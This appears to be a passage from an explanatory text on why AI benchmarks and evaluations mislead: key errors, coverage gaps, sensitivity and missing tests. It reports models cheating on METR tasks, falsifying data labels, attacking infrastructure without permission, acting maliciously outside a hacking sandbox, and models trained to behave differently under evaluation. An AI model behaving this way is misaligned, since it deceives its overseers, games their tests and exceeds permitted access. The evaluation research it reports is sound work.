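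In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in fifteen older benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They sampled questions from most of them, gave each question to several leading models, and inspected every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One question from the mathematics benchmark SVAMP states that there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the key's answer was 2. Excluding the one benchmark with pictures, about 11% of the 3,062 questions needed correction or removal.

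Removing the faulty questions from SVAMP cut the average model's apparent error rate from 6.3% (18.8 errors on the original 300 questions) to 1.6% (4.3 errors on the remaining 273). In eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, faults in the benchmark caused at least three-quarters of the apparent errors. They caused about half on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and only a tenth on the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to.

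Vendrow and colleagues found real failures among the last few percent of errors on such benchmarks. Many developers had assumed that these errors were all due to bad questions and had stopped reporting the scores. Most of the 24 models tested said that a pen, not the coffee it had stirred, "got full of ink". When asked which of two events happened second, three models named the first one more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

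These models all date from January 2025 or earlier, so the error counts don't describe current ones. But faults in the answer keys remain as models improve, so they make up a growing share of apparent model errors. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, made no errors on the cleaned SVAMP questions, so any errors counted against it on the original set came from faults in the benchmark.

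The cleaning method misses a bad question if every model agrees with the key, so the number of faults it finds is a lower bound. People also make mistakes when they correct a key. Experts had already revised 100 of the same mathematics questions for another project, and the two revisions disagreed on one question. An expert had accidentally replaced its right answer with a wrong one. A 1% error rate in the key matters little when models fail half the questions, but it would double the apparent error rate of a model that is wrong 1% of the time.

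### The audits of 2026

The same problem affects benchmarks for much harder work. SWE-bench Verified grades programming by running tests on the model's code. OpenAI created the set of 500 tasks in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate task for faults. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least 59.4% of these were flawed. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task required a function named get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so working code that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

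The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of repeated failure. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set, which is still far above the 5% to 10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It is also close to the 19.1% of tasks that the best models were failing by then, so faulty tests could have caused much of the remaining error.

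Auditing only failures can't show how often bad code passes. A faulty test also may not fail every model equally. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included a parameter name that the tests required but the task description omitted. It had apparently memorized the name from the software's published release notes. Equally good code from a model that hadn't memorized the name would have failed, so the false-fail rate differs between models, as it can when a model does the grading.

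OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Nobody in this audit reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the true share could be higher.

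This time the faults included overly lenient tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If at least 27.4% of the tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed some of them, through luck, memorized solutions or lenient tests. The score alone doesn't show whether correcting the benchmark would raise or lower it.

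Developers can badly understate the number of errors in their own benchmarks, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath, a set of original research-level mathematics problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, but when Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed again, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction. Later, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a conservative figure. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision released in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems. An error in a problem doesn't always change a model's grade, so 42% isn't a false-fail rate. But scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's announcements. The old scores were therefore more useful for comparing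 models than for estimating how often any one of them was wrong.

### When the rule for success is in dispute

Graders sometimes agree about what a model did but not about whether it should count as success. METR (2026), an organization that tests what AI models can do, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. On METR's programming tasks, it detected GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

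METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scored this way, GPT-5.6 had a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Counting those attempts as successes instead raised the time horizon to more than 270 hours.

Counting cheating as failure suits someone who wants to hand the model a task and rely on the result. But it may underestimate how difficult a task the model can do, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work without cheating. Counting cheating as success can overestimate it, because finding a loophole can be much easier than doing the task. Both rules also depend on METR detecting the cheating, and that detection has its own false alarms and misses.

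Discarding the disputed attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. The estimate became 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Adding more long tasks would narrow that interval, but evaluators would still have to decide whether cheating counts as success.

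## Which inputs a test set covers

Accurate grading shows which answers in a test were wrong, but not how a model would do on questions unlike those in the test. Coverage is the extent to which a test set includes the kinds of input found in the target population. When coverage is poor, a model can have a low error rate overall but a high one for some of its users.

### Small subgroups

Suppose 1% of the company's million questions are in Portuguese and the rest are in English, and the model gets 30% of the Portuguese ones wrong but only 1.7% of the English ones. As in the earlier example about drug doses, the overall error rate of 2% doesn't show how much worse the model does on the Portuguese questions.

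If 1% of the questions a model receives are in Portuguese, a random test of 1,000 questions will contain about ten of them. If the model gets three of the ten wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for its Portuguese error rate runs from 11% to 60%. If its true Portuguese error rate is 30%, there is a 15% chance that it gets at most one of the ten wrong, which would look reassuring. Even if it answers all ten correctly, the 95% upper limit on its Portuguese error rate is 26%.

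To estimate the Portuguese error rate to within five points, the evaluator needs about 320 Portuguese questions. The evaluator would have to draw about 32,000 questions at random from the whole log to get that many. It is much less work to sort the log by language and draw 320 from the Portuguese part. The evaluator can still get the overall rate by weighting each language's rate by its share of use.

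An evaluator can sort the log only into subgroups they have thought of and can recognize. Language is easy to detect, but the log may not show which users are children. A rare subgroup, such as questions containing a particular product code, may not appear in the test at all.

Overall scores are also bad at showing when a subgroup gets worse. If an update made the model fail on every Portuguese question, the overall error rate would rise from 2% to 2.7%, which is within the test's margin of 0.87 points. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) describes the same problem in machine-generated tests for AI agents. A defect that affects only some scenarios can't lower the overall score by more than those scenarios contribute to it, and an evaluator can calculate this limit before any defect appears. For most of the defects whose affected scenarios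 the researchers could identify, the largest possible drop was too small to meet their threshold for detection. Adding more scenarios in the same proportions doesn't change this limit, so the paper proposes changing the scoring instead. The study was a small pilot with one agent model, which also played the user and the judge, but the limit follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the pilot's results.

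### Several environments at once

A company with many kinds of customer may want a separate error rate for each. Wu and colleagues calculate how many test questions this takes if every estimate has to be within a margin ε of the truth. For m environments with nothing in common, the number is on the order of

m / ε²

The proof gives each environment its own single question. A separate coin toss for each question decides whether the model's chance of getting it wrong is 2ε above or 2ε below one half. Answers to one question contain no information about the others, so the evaluator needs on the order of 1/ε² answers to each. For a margin ε of five percentage points, 1/ε² is 400, so 20 unrelated environments take roughly 8,000 answers. Estimating only the worst environment's error rate takes no fewer, because the evaluator doesn't know in advance which environment is worst.

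The proof uses error rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. An evaluator who knows the rates are low needs fewer questions for the same margin, but will usually want a smaller margin.

Environments often overlap, so one test can serve several of them. For example, two groups of customers might ask the same billing and technical questions in different proportions. Group A's questions are 80% billing and 20% technical, and group B's are the reverse. The evaluator can draw a test that is half billing and half technical, then reweight the results for each group, as in importance sampling. For group A, each billing question counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times and each technical question 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times.

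Uneven weights make an estimate less precise, because fewer answers determine most of it. The average squared weight measures this loss. Here it is (1.6² + 0.4²)/2 = 1.36, so the test needs up to about 36% more questions than a test of one group alone. Subtracting 1 gives the chi-squared divergence between the group's questions and the test's:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p(x)²/q(x) − 1

where p(x) is the share of question x in the group (here p is a distribution, not the error rate) and q(x) is its share in the test. The chi-squared radius, V, is what remains for the worst-served group when the evaluator has chosen the best possible mixture q. In each row of this table, the best mixture is half and half.

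| Group A's questions | Group B's questions | Radius V | Factor 1 + V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% billing, 40% technical | 40% billing, 60% technical | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 80% billing, 20% technical | 20% billing, 80% technical | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| All billing | All technical | 1 | 2 |

In the last row the groups have nothing in common, and the evaluator in effect needs two separate tests. With m such groups the factor is m, which matches the formula for unrelated environments. In general, Wu and colleagues prove that a number of questions on the order of

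(1 + V) · log(m/δ) / ε²

is enough to estimate all m error rates, where δ is the accepted probability that at least one estimate misses its margin. The number of environments now enters only through its logarithm. A test can even cover an infinite family of environments if they resemble one another closely enough. In one example, every environment produces strings of k coin flips and only the bias of the coin varies. The number of tests needed then grows roughly with the square root of k.

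These savings assume that the evaluator knows which questions occur in each environment and how often, and that the model's chance of error on a given question is the same in every environment. The Portuguese translation of a billing question is a different input, so the evaluator can't substitute the English version for it in the calculation.

### A hidden block of failures

Worst-case claims are much harder to support. Suppose a model is asked to add two whole numbers below 1,048,576. There are 2⁴⁰ possible pairs, or about 1.1 trillion, and an evaluator who can only ask the model questions wants to know how many it gets wrong, to within 500.

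Wu and colleagues prove that this is impossible with far fewer queries than there are inputs. In their argument, a coin toss decides which of two models is tested. One is always right, and the other fails on a randomly placed block of consecutive inputs, here 1,001 pairs in some fixed order. With 270 million queries, the chance of hitting the block is at most 270 million × 1,001 / 2⁴⁰, or about a quarter. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because until a query hits the block, every answer is right and the evaluator learns nothing from it.

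If every query misses, the two models give identical answers. No estimate is within 500 of both 0 and 1,001, so any estimate is wrong for at least one of the models. The probability that every query misses is at least 3/4, and the two models were equally likely, so the evaluator fails at least 3/8 of the time.

Even a simple model can contain such a hidden block, because checking whether an input lies in the block takes only two comparisons, one with its start and one with its end. The theorem therefore holds even for small Boolean circuits (networks of elementary logic operations), and even when the number of queries exceeds the length of the circuit's full description. Wu and colleagues expect a similar result for neural networks but have not proved it.

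The theorem is consistent with the earlier results on sampling. The failing model's average error rate is 1,001/2⁴⁰, or about one in a billion. After 270 million correct answers to random questions, the rule of three correctly gives an upper limit of about one in 90 million. But across 1.1 trillion inputs, that limit allows about 12,000 failures, so the evaluator has shown that the average error rate is tiny but still can't tell whether the model can add.

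If a service's questions are spread evenly over all pairs, this hardly matters, because the chance that any of a million questions will fall inside the block is less than 0.1%. It matters a great deal if somebody is searching for a failure, or if all of one customer's figures are inside the block.

### Guarantees from known structure

A few tests can support a claim about every input if the evaluator knows enough about how the answers are related. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, each of which selects certain positions in a string of bits and equals 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd.

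Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. This is because at least one position affects only one of the functions. Flipping the bit there changes that function's result but not the other's, so of any two strings that differ only in that bit, the functions agree on one and disagree on the other. If the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, each random test has an even chance of exposing a wrong function. A wrong function has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 random tests, whether there are a thousand possible inputs or a trillion.

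The 20 tests prove so much only because the evaluator already knew how the model's answers on some inputs constrain its answers on others. A model that computed the right parity everywhere except in a small hidden block of inputs would also pass the tests. Evaluators have no comparable knowledge about language models.

With access to a model's internals, an evaluator can sometimes derive the structure instead of assuming it. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a specification on every permitted input. Wu and colleagues cite two papers from 2017 on verifying neural networks, one by Ehlers and one by Katz and colleagues. Many such networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged if it is positive. A network with two of these units might compute

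y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

for any x between −1 and 2. The specification is that y never exceeds 2. A proof takes three cases:

- If x is below 0, only the second unit is active, so y = 1 − x, which is at most 2.
- If x is between 0 and 1, both are active and y = 1.
- If x is above 1, only the first is active, so y = x, which is at most 2.

Three short calculations thus settle the question for infinitely many inputs, which no amount of sampling could do. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verification software rules out large groups of cases together instead of checking each one, but the number of cases still limits the size of network it can handle. Commercial language models are many orders of magnitude larger than that limit.

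A proof also needs a mathematical specification. "The output never exceeds 2" is such a specification, but nobody can write one for "the answer to the customer's question is correct". Formal verification is therefore more promising for a small component with a precisely defined job than for a whole chatbot.

### Neuron coverage

For networks too large to verify, researchers have looked for a way to measure how thoroughly a test set exercises a model. Programmers often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. This doesn't work for neural networks, which run nearly the same code on every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), ten inputs ran 100% of the networks' code but activated fewer than 34% of their neurons. The paper instead proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test input activates.

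A small number of tests can achieve high neuron coverage. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes a demonstration in which 25 randomly picked images of handwritten digits, with small adjustments, gave complete coverage. In the two-unit network above, the inputs −1 and 2 each activate a different unit, so two tests achieve 100% coverage. But neither input falls in the range from 0 to 1, where both units are active. Tests with full coverage can similarly miss a fault that depends on a combination of neurons.

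More refined measures divide each neuron's range of activity into sections, or track how neurons in neighboring layers change together. A test set with higher coverage on such measures does not always expose more faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports an experiment on an image classifier with 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. The sets contained different proportions of adversarial images, which are images altered to make the network fail. The correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial images was −0.54, so the sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer of them.

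A model's errors on adversarial images are an imperfect guide to its errors on ordinary ones. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that subsets of test images revealed, and concluded that "coverage metrics are not a good indicator of fault detection". *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states a similar conclusion in its title.

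All these experiments used image classifiers, some of them very small, so they don't directly show how such measures would perform on language models. The basic weakness would remain, however, because neuron coverage can show that parts of a network have gone untested, but even high coverage is little evidence that the network gave the right answer for the right reasons, or would do so again on a different input.

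### Combinations of features

Evaluators can also define coverage by the inputs themselves. Suppose the company describes each question by five features, such as its language, topic and length, and each feature has four possible values. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each combination once would take more questions than the company's whole test contains, but a well-chosen set of 16 questions can include every pair of values from any two features.

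Covering all pairs works well if failures depend on at most two features. Any three features have 64 combinations of values, and 16 questions can include at most a quarter of them. If the model fails only on long Portuguese questions about tax, the test will probably miss the failure. Even a test that includes that combination once may miss it, since the model may fail on only some questions of that kind.

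The idea has a longer history in robotics, where testers try to cover the situations a machine will meet. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) points out that earlier proposals had produced manageable test sets without checking how well those sets found faults.

A more recent comparison suggests that a test set's coverage of features is fairly separate from its ability to find failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) evaluates programs that generate test inputs with chosen features and search for failures. The most diverse of these programs scored 78% on the paper's coverage measure, the same as random sampling, but was substantially better at detecting failures. The coverage score may be slightly too high, because the language model that wrote the test questions sometimes failed to give them the intended features.

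### Choosing subgroups from prior knowledge

An evaluator with a large set of graded answers can search every combination of features for subgroups where the model does badly. Rauba, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Testing*, point out that checking each subgroup is a separate hypothesis test. If an evaluator checks 100 subgroups at the usual 5% level and the model is equally good in all of them, about five will look bad by chance.

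The evaluator can demand stronger evidence from each subgroup, but will then miss more real problems. Take a subgroup of 20 questions in which the model's true error rate is 20%, compared with 2% overall. A single test at the 5% level flags the subgroup if at least three answers are wrong, which happens 79% of the time. To allow for testing 100 subgroups, the evaluator might lower the level to 0.05%. The test then flags the subgroup only if at least five answers are wrong, and the chance of finding the problem falls to 37%.

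Rauba and colleagues therefore recommend testing a few subgroups in which there is some reason to expect failures. Their system uses a language model to generate these subgroups, with reasons, and then checks each one against the data. One subgroup it generated for a healthcare dataset was elderly patients, on the grounds that their more complex conditions would make a predictive model less accurate. Accuracy for patients aged 72 and over differed from the average by 19 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Accuracy for another subgroup, patients with two or more other illnesses, differed by only 2.7 points, which could easily have been chance.

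This approach makes better use of limited data, but it covers only the weaknesses that a person or a language model can think of. The dataset must also record the relevant feature. For example, evaluators can't check the model's accuracy for patients over 72 if the records leave out their ages.

### More tests of the same kind

A longer test doesn't fill gaps in coverage if the new questions resemble the old ones. Ten thousand more English questions would give the company a very precise estimate of the error rate in English but leave the Portuguese rate as uncertain as before.

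*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) gives an exact calculation for systems that generate several candidate answers and deliver the one with the highest score. The score might come from a second model or from automated checks, and a high-scoring answer can still be wrong. With 8 candidates, the delivered answer's score falls in the top 1% of possible scores only 8% of the time, compared with 63% of the time with 100 candidates. A test with few candidates is therefore weak evidence about the answers that a search with more candidates will deliver.

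Fitas used programs written by models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the smaller model, he measured the average accuracy for every number of candidates from 1 to 8. These eight averages were compatible with any accuracy from 18.6% to 99.2% for a search with 100 candidates. The actual figure was 71.5%. For the larger model, the range was 30.5% to 99.6% and the actual figure was 78.8%. The extreme values come from artificial patterns of right and wrong answers, so they are possible but unlikely. Repeating the same eight measurements could never rule them out, though, because these patterns all produce the same eight averages.

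The remedy is to record how high each candidate scored and to check more of the high-scoring ones. Fitas compared this with checking 500 answers picked evenly across all scores. For the smaller model, he measured the largest error in estimated accuracy across searches of 1 to 100 candidates. In 95% of trials, this error was at most 14.3 points with even checking and 6.0 points when more high-scoring answers were checked. The mathematical results assume that the candidates are independent and that the person or program checking them is always right. The experiments reused existing data.

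Fitas also found a subgroup problem in a separate collection of answers to school mathematics questions. As the search grew from 1 to 4,096 candidates, the average accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 76.8% to 88.2%. But accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on 14 of the 127 questions, including one where it fell by 48 points. A company that checked only the average would miss these declines.

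### Tasks longer than those in the test

METR's time horizons show what happens when models improve beyond the range a test covers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which a curve fitted to the model's results on tasks of different lengths crosses a 50% chance of success.

The average can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

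To locate the crossing point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including some that the model usually fails. The suite it introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person an estimated eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured how long people actually take for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little to set an upper limit on its time horizon. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the estimate as 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

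An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Running the same tasks again would reduce the effect of luck in individual attempts but provide no evidence about longer tasks.

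Adding long tasks helps. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous one. For Claude Opus 4.5, this and other changes to the suite lowered the upper end of the interval from about 21 hours to 12, while the estimate rose only from 4.8 hours to 5.3.

The change of tasks also altered the apparent rate of progress. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old suite and every 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new figure is within the old one's confidence interval, but METR concludes that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks the suite includes.

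Extrapolating the curve beyond the longest tasks requires knowing its shape. METR assumes that difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If the curve has a flat stretch inside the tested range, it could have another beyond it, which evaluators could find only by testing longer tasks.

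A test set's coverage also depends on more than task length. Most of METR's tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. When METR applied the same method to tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at perceiving what was on it (METR, 2026).

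In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the earlier suite. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but did worse on those that require judgment. In one new task, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the results useful.

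## Whether a test would reveal a failure that exists

Even a test with the right kinds of question can miss a failure. Suppose the company's model answers questions correctly but invents a web address whenever a customer asks where to read more. If the grader checks only the answer, the model passes with or without this fault, so a pass is no evidence that the fault is absent. A pass is evidence against a fault only to the extent that a model with the fault would have been likely to fail. A test's sensitivity to a failure is the probability that the test would show that failure if the model had it.

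### Severe tests and power

The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls her account of evidence severe testing. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) summarizes it as the view that a claim gains credibility by passing a test that would very probably have detected a flaw if one existed. Some philosophers place a similar condition on knowledge.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the sensitivity. Suppose the evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that the model has a certain fault, and a model without the fault always passes.

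| Test's sensitivity to the fault | Chance of the fault after a pass |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 33% | 14% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 98% | 0.5% |

Power, a statistical concept closely related to severity, is the probability that a test rejects a hypothesis when a specified alternative is true. Suppose the company rejects any model that fails more than 40 of 1,000 questions. It would reject a model with a 5% error rate about 92% of the time, but a model with a 4.2% error rate only about 58% of the time. A test's power therefore depends on the size of the failure.

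Power depends on the rule for passing, which the evaluator sets before the test. Severity also depends on the actual result. If the model fails 20 questions, the claim that its error rate is below 3% has passed a severe test, because a model with a 3% error rate would have failed more than 20 about 97% of the time. The claim that its error rate is below 2.2% has not, because a model with that rate would have failed more than 20 only about 62% of the time.

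A test with too few runs can easily miss a rare failure. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the flagship model it released in September, includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one falsification.

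### A test that assumes the flaw

When a model passes unless somebody finds a fault, a weak test favors the model. Coston instead proposes a test, for algorithms that predict a yes-or-no outcome, that starts from the assumption that the algorithm predicts the wrong thing. The algorithm passes only if the data overturn that assumption.

St. George's Medical School used an admissions algorithm trained on its own past decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. Checking it against more past decisions would not have exposed the problem, because those decisions had the same bias. Nobody can directly observe whether an applicant would thrive, so evaluators must use proxies. Coston distinguishes permissible proxies, such as grades, from impermissible ones, such as gender.

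The test first recalibrates the algorithm's predictions separately for each outcome, so that a difference in how common the outcomes are doesn't distort the comparison. It then compares the average loss, a measure of how far predictions are from what happened. The algorithm passes only if there is statistically clear evidence that

average loss on the impermissible proxy > average loss on every permissible proxy

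An algorithm will seldom pass the test if it predicts gender as well as it predicts permissible outcomes such as grades. A good algorithm will also fail if there is too little data, so Coston treats a failure as inconclusive. In an admissions example, the test showed that an algorithm predicted the permissible outcomes better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. This doesn't prove that the algorithm was predicting race.

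The company applies the same logic if it releases the model only when the upper limit on its error rate is below 1%. Even a perfect model couldn't meet that requirement on a test with only ten questions.

Coston's test covers only the impermissible quantities that someone has thought to name. It is also relative, so an algorithm can predict gender quite well and still pass, as long as it predicts grades better.

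### Three steps to a detection

For a test to reveal a fault, three things have to happen on the same question:

- The question falls in the region where the model can fail. The probability of this, c, depends on the test's coverage.
- The failure appears in the model's answer, with probability t.
- The grader notices it, with probability g.

One question therefore reveals the fault with probability c × t × g, and n independent questions reveal it at least once with probability

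1 − (1 − ctg)ⁿ

Suppose the model confuses milligrams with micrograms in half the questions that require converting between them, and the grader notices 80% of these mistakes. If 1% of questions require the conversion, ctg is 0.004 and a test of 1,000 questions has a 98% chance of revealing the fault. If only 0.1% require it, the chance falls to 33%, although the model would still give about 500 such wrong answers in the company's million.

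In the second case, a perfect grader and a fault that appeared every time would together raise the chance of finding the fault only from 33% to 63%. Including ten times as many conversion questions instead would raise it to 98%, but the evaluator would have to suspect the fault to do that.

The formula also assumes that the grader's misses are independent. Suppose there are five equally likely kinds of fault, and the grader always notices four of them and never notices the fifth. Then g is 80%, but a test of any length has at most an 80% chance of revealing the fault. Somebody also has to recognize that a failure the grader found is evidence of a fault. A dose error among 20 ordinary failures can look like just another one, and the company may fix that single answer without discovering the fault behind it.

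### Planted faults

Evaluators can't measure t or g for an unknown fault, but they can plant a known one and see whether the test finds it. Software engineers do this in mutation testing. They make many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and run the tests on every copy. The share of altered copies that fail at least one test is an estimate of the tests' sensitivity. Engineers have to exclude changes that don't affect what the program does, because no test could detect them.

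The company could similarly train 50 copies of its model, each to have a different fault. If its test exposed 40 of the faults, the estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 67% to 89%. Adding known wrong answers to those being graded would measure only g, as in the earlier checks on graders.

Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known quirk or failure. Tim Hua and colleagues trained some on synthetic documents so that they would write Python type hints, which label the kinds of data in a program, when they were being evaluated. In *measuring non verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats extra type hints as a sign that a model has recognized a test. The researcher can then estimate how often the model recognizes a test without saying so, by comparing the extra type hints with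 how often its written reasoning mentions being tested.

An older model with a known failure can serve the same purpose as a planted fault. OpenAI took the hardest exercises from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, and hid a second prize in infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on this bait in 55.4% of cases at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Sol's result shows that the test can expose the failure. A model that attacked as often as Sol would have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of going ten exercises without an attack.

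OpenAI cautions that Astra's clean result doesn't establish that it would respect every limit in real use. In another test, by UK AISI, Astra worked on simulated hacking exercises that seemed to have internet access by accident. It performed malicious actions outside the exercise, such as trying to get harmful code into public software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra performed such actions in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test was highly sensitive to one way of exceeding permission but had missed the one UK AISI found.

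Planted faults may have the same weakness, because they are limited to what somebody could describe in advance. If researchers train a fault into a model until it appears reliably, t is high. A natural fault like Astra's false labels may appear once in several hundred runs, and a test that catches 80% of the planted faults could easily miss it. An evaluator can reduce this problem by planting faults of different strengths and reporting the sensitivity for each. Even then, the results apply only to planted faults unless the evaluator compares them with natural faults in the same kind of model. Faults from an older model are natural, but the new model may not share them. The failure predictors that Uesato and colleagues trained on earlier agents had the same limitation.

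### When tests for the worst dangers are missing

Some tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping somebody build a weapon, rather than wrong answers. The failure these tests should reveal is an ability the model has that evaluators don't know about. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this kind of testing mathematically.

The model places all dangers on a single scale of severity. An AI system has a true danger level y_t, and evaluators report ŷ, the highest level at which any test detects an ability. The sensitivity function r(u) gives the rate at which tests detect dangers near level u. Bova and colleagues assume no false alarms, so tests above the system's true level never detect anything.

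To find the chance of an underestimate, start at the true level and move down the scale. In a small step of width du, the tests detect the ability with probability r(u)du and miss it with probability 1 − r(u)du. Multiplying the chances of a miss over all the steps down to a level y gives

F(y) = exp( −∫ r(u) du ), with the integral running from y to y_t

F(y) is the probability that the evaluators' estimate is no higher than y. If a government or developer has promised to act at the threshold y, F(y) is the chance that the tests fail to detect the crossing.

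The table applies the formula to a system at level 10, the top of the scale. In the lower two rows, the evaluators have hardly any tests for dangers above level 6, and r drops to 0.1 there.

| Tests | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing if r is otherwise 0.5 | If r is otherwise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | 5 | 8% | less than 0.01% |
| Sensitivity drops above level 6 | 5 | 41% | 9% |
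| Sensitivity drops above level 6 | 8 | 82% | 82% |

These results match those Bova and colleagues report: just under 10% with consistent but weak testing, about 40% after the drop, and more than 80% when the threshold lies beyond it. In the last row, making the tests below level 6 four times as sensitive has no effect, because only tests above the threshold can show that a system has crossed it.

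The estimated danger also levels off while the real danger keeps rising. With an r of 2 up to level 6 and 0.1 beyond it, a system at level 10 would appear on average to be at about 6.4. Policymakers who saw this might conclude that progress had slowed. The paper calls this bias positive, but by its own formula it is negative, since the estimate is too low.

If evaluators put every test near the threshold, they would not see systems approaching it and would have little time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a limited budget between tests for severe dangers and tests near the current estimated level.

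The figures are illustrations, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real dangers don't fit on one scale, and nobody has a good way to work out r from an actual set of evaluations. The conclusion about missing tests hardly depends on these details, because whatever the shape of r, easy tests can't show that a system has a severe ability they don't measure.

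### Weak prompting and deliberate underperformance

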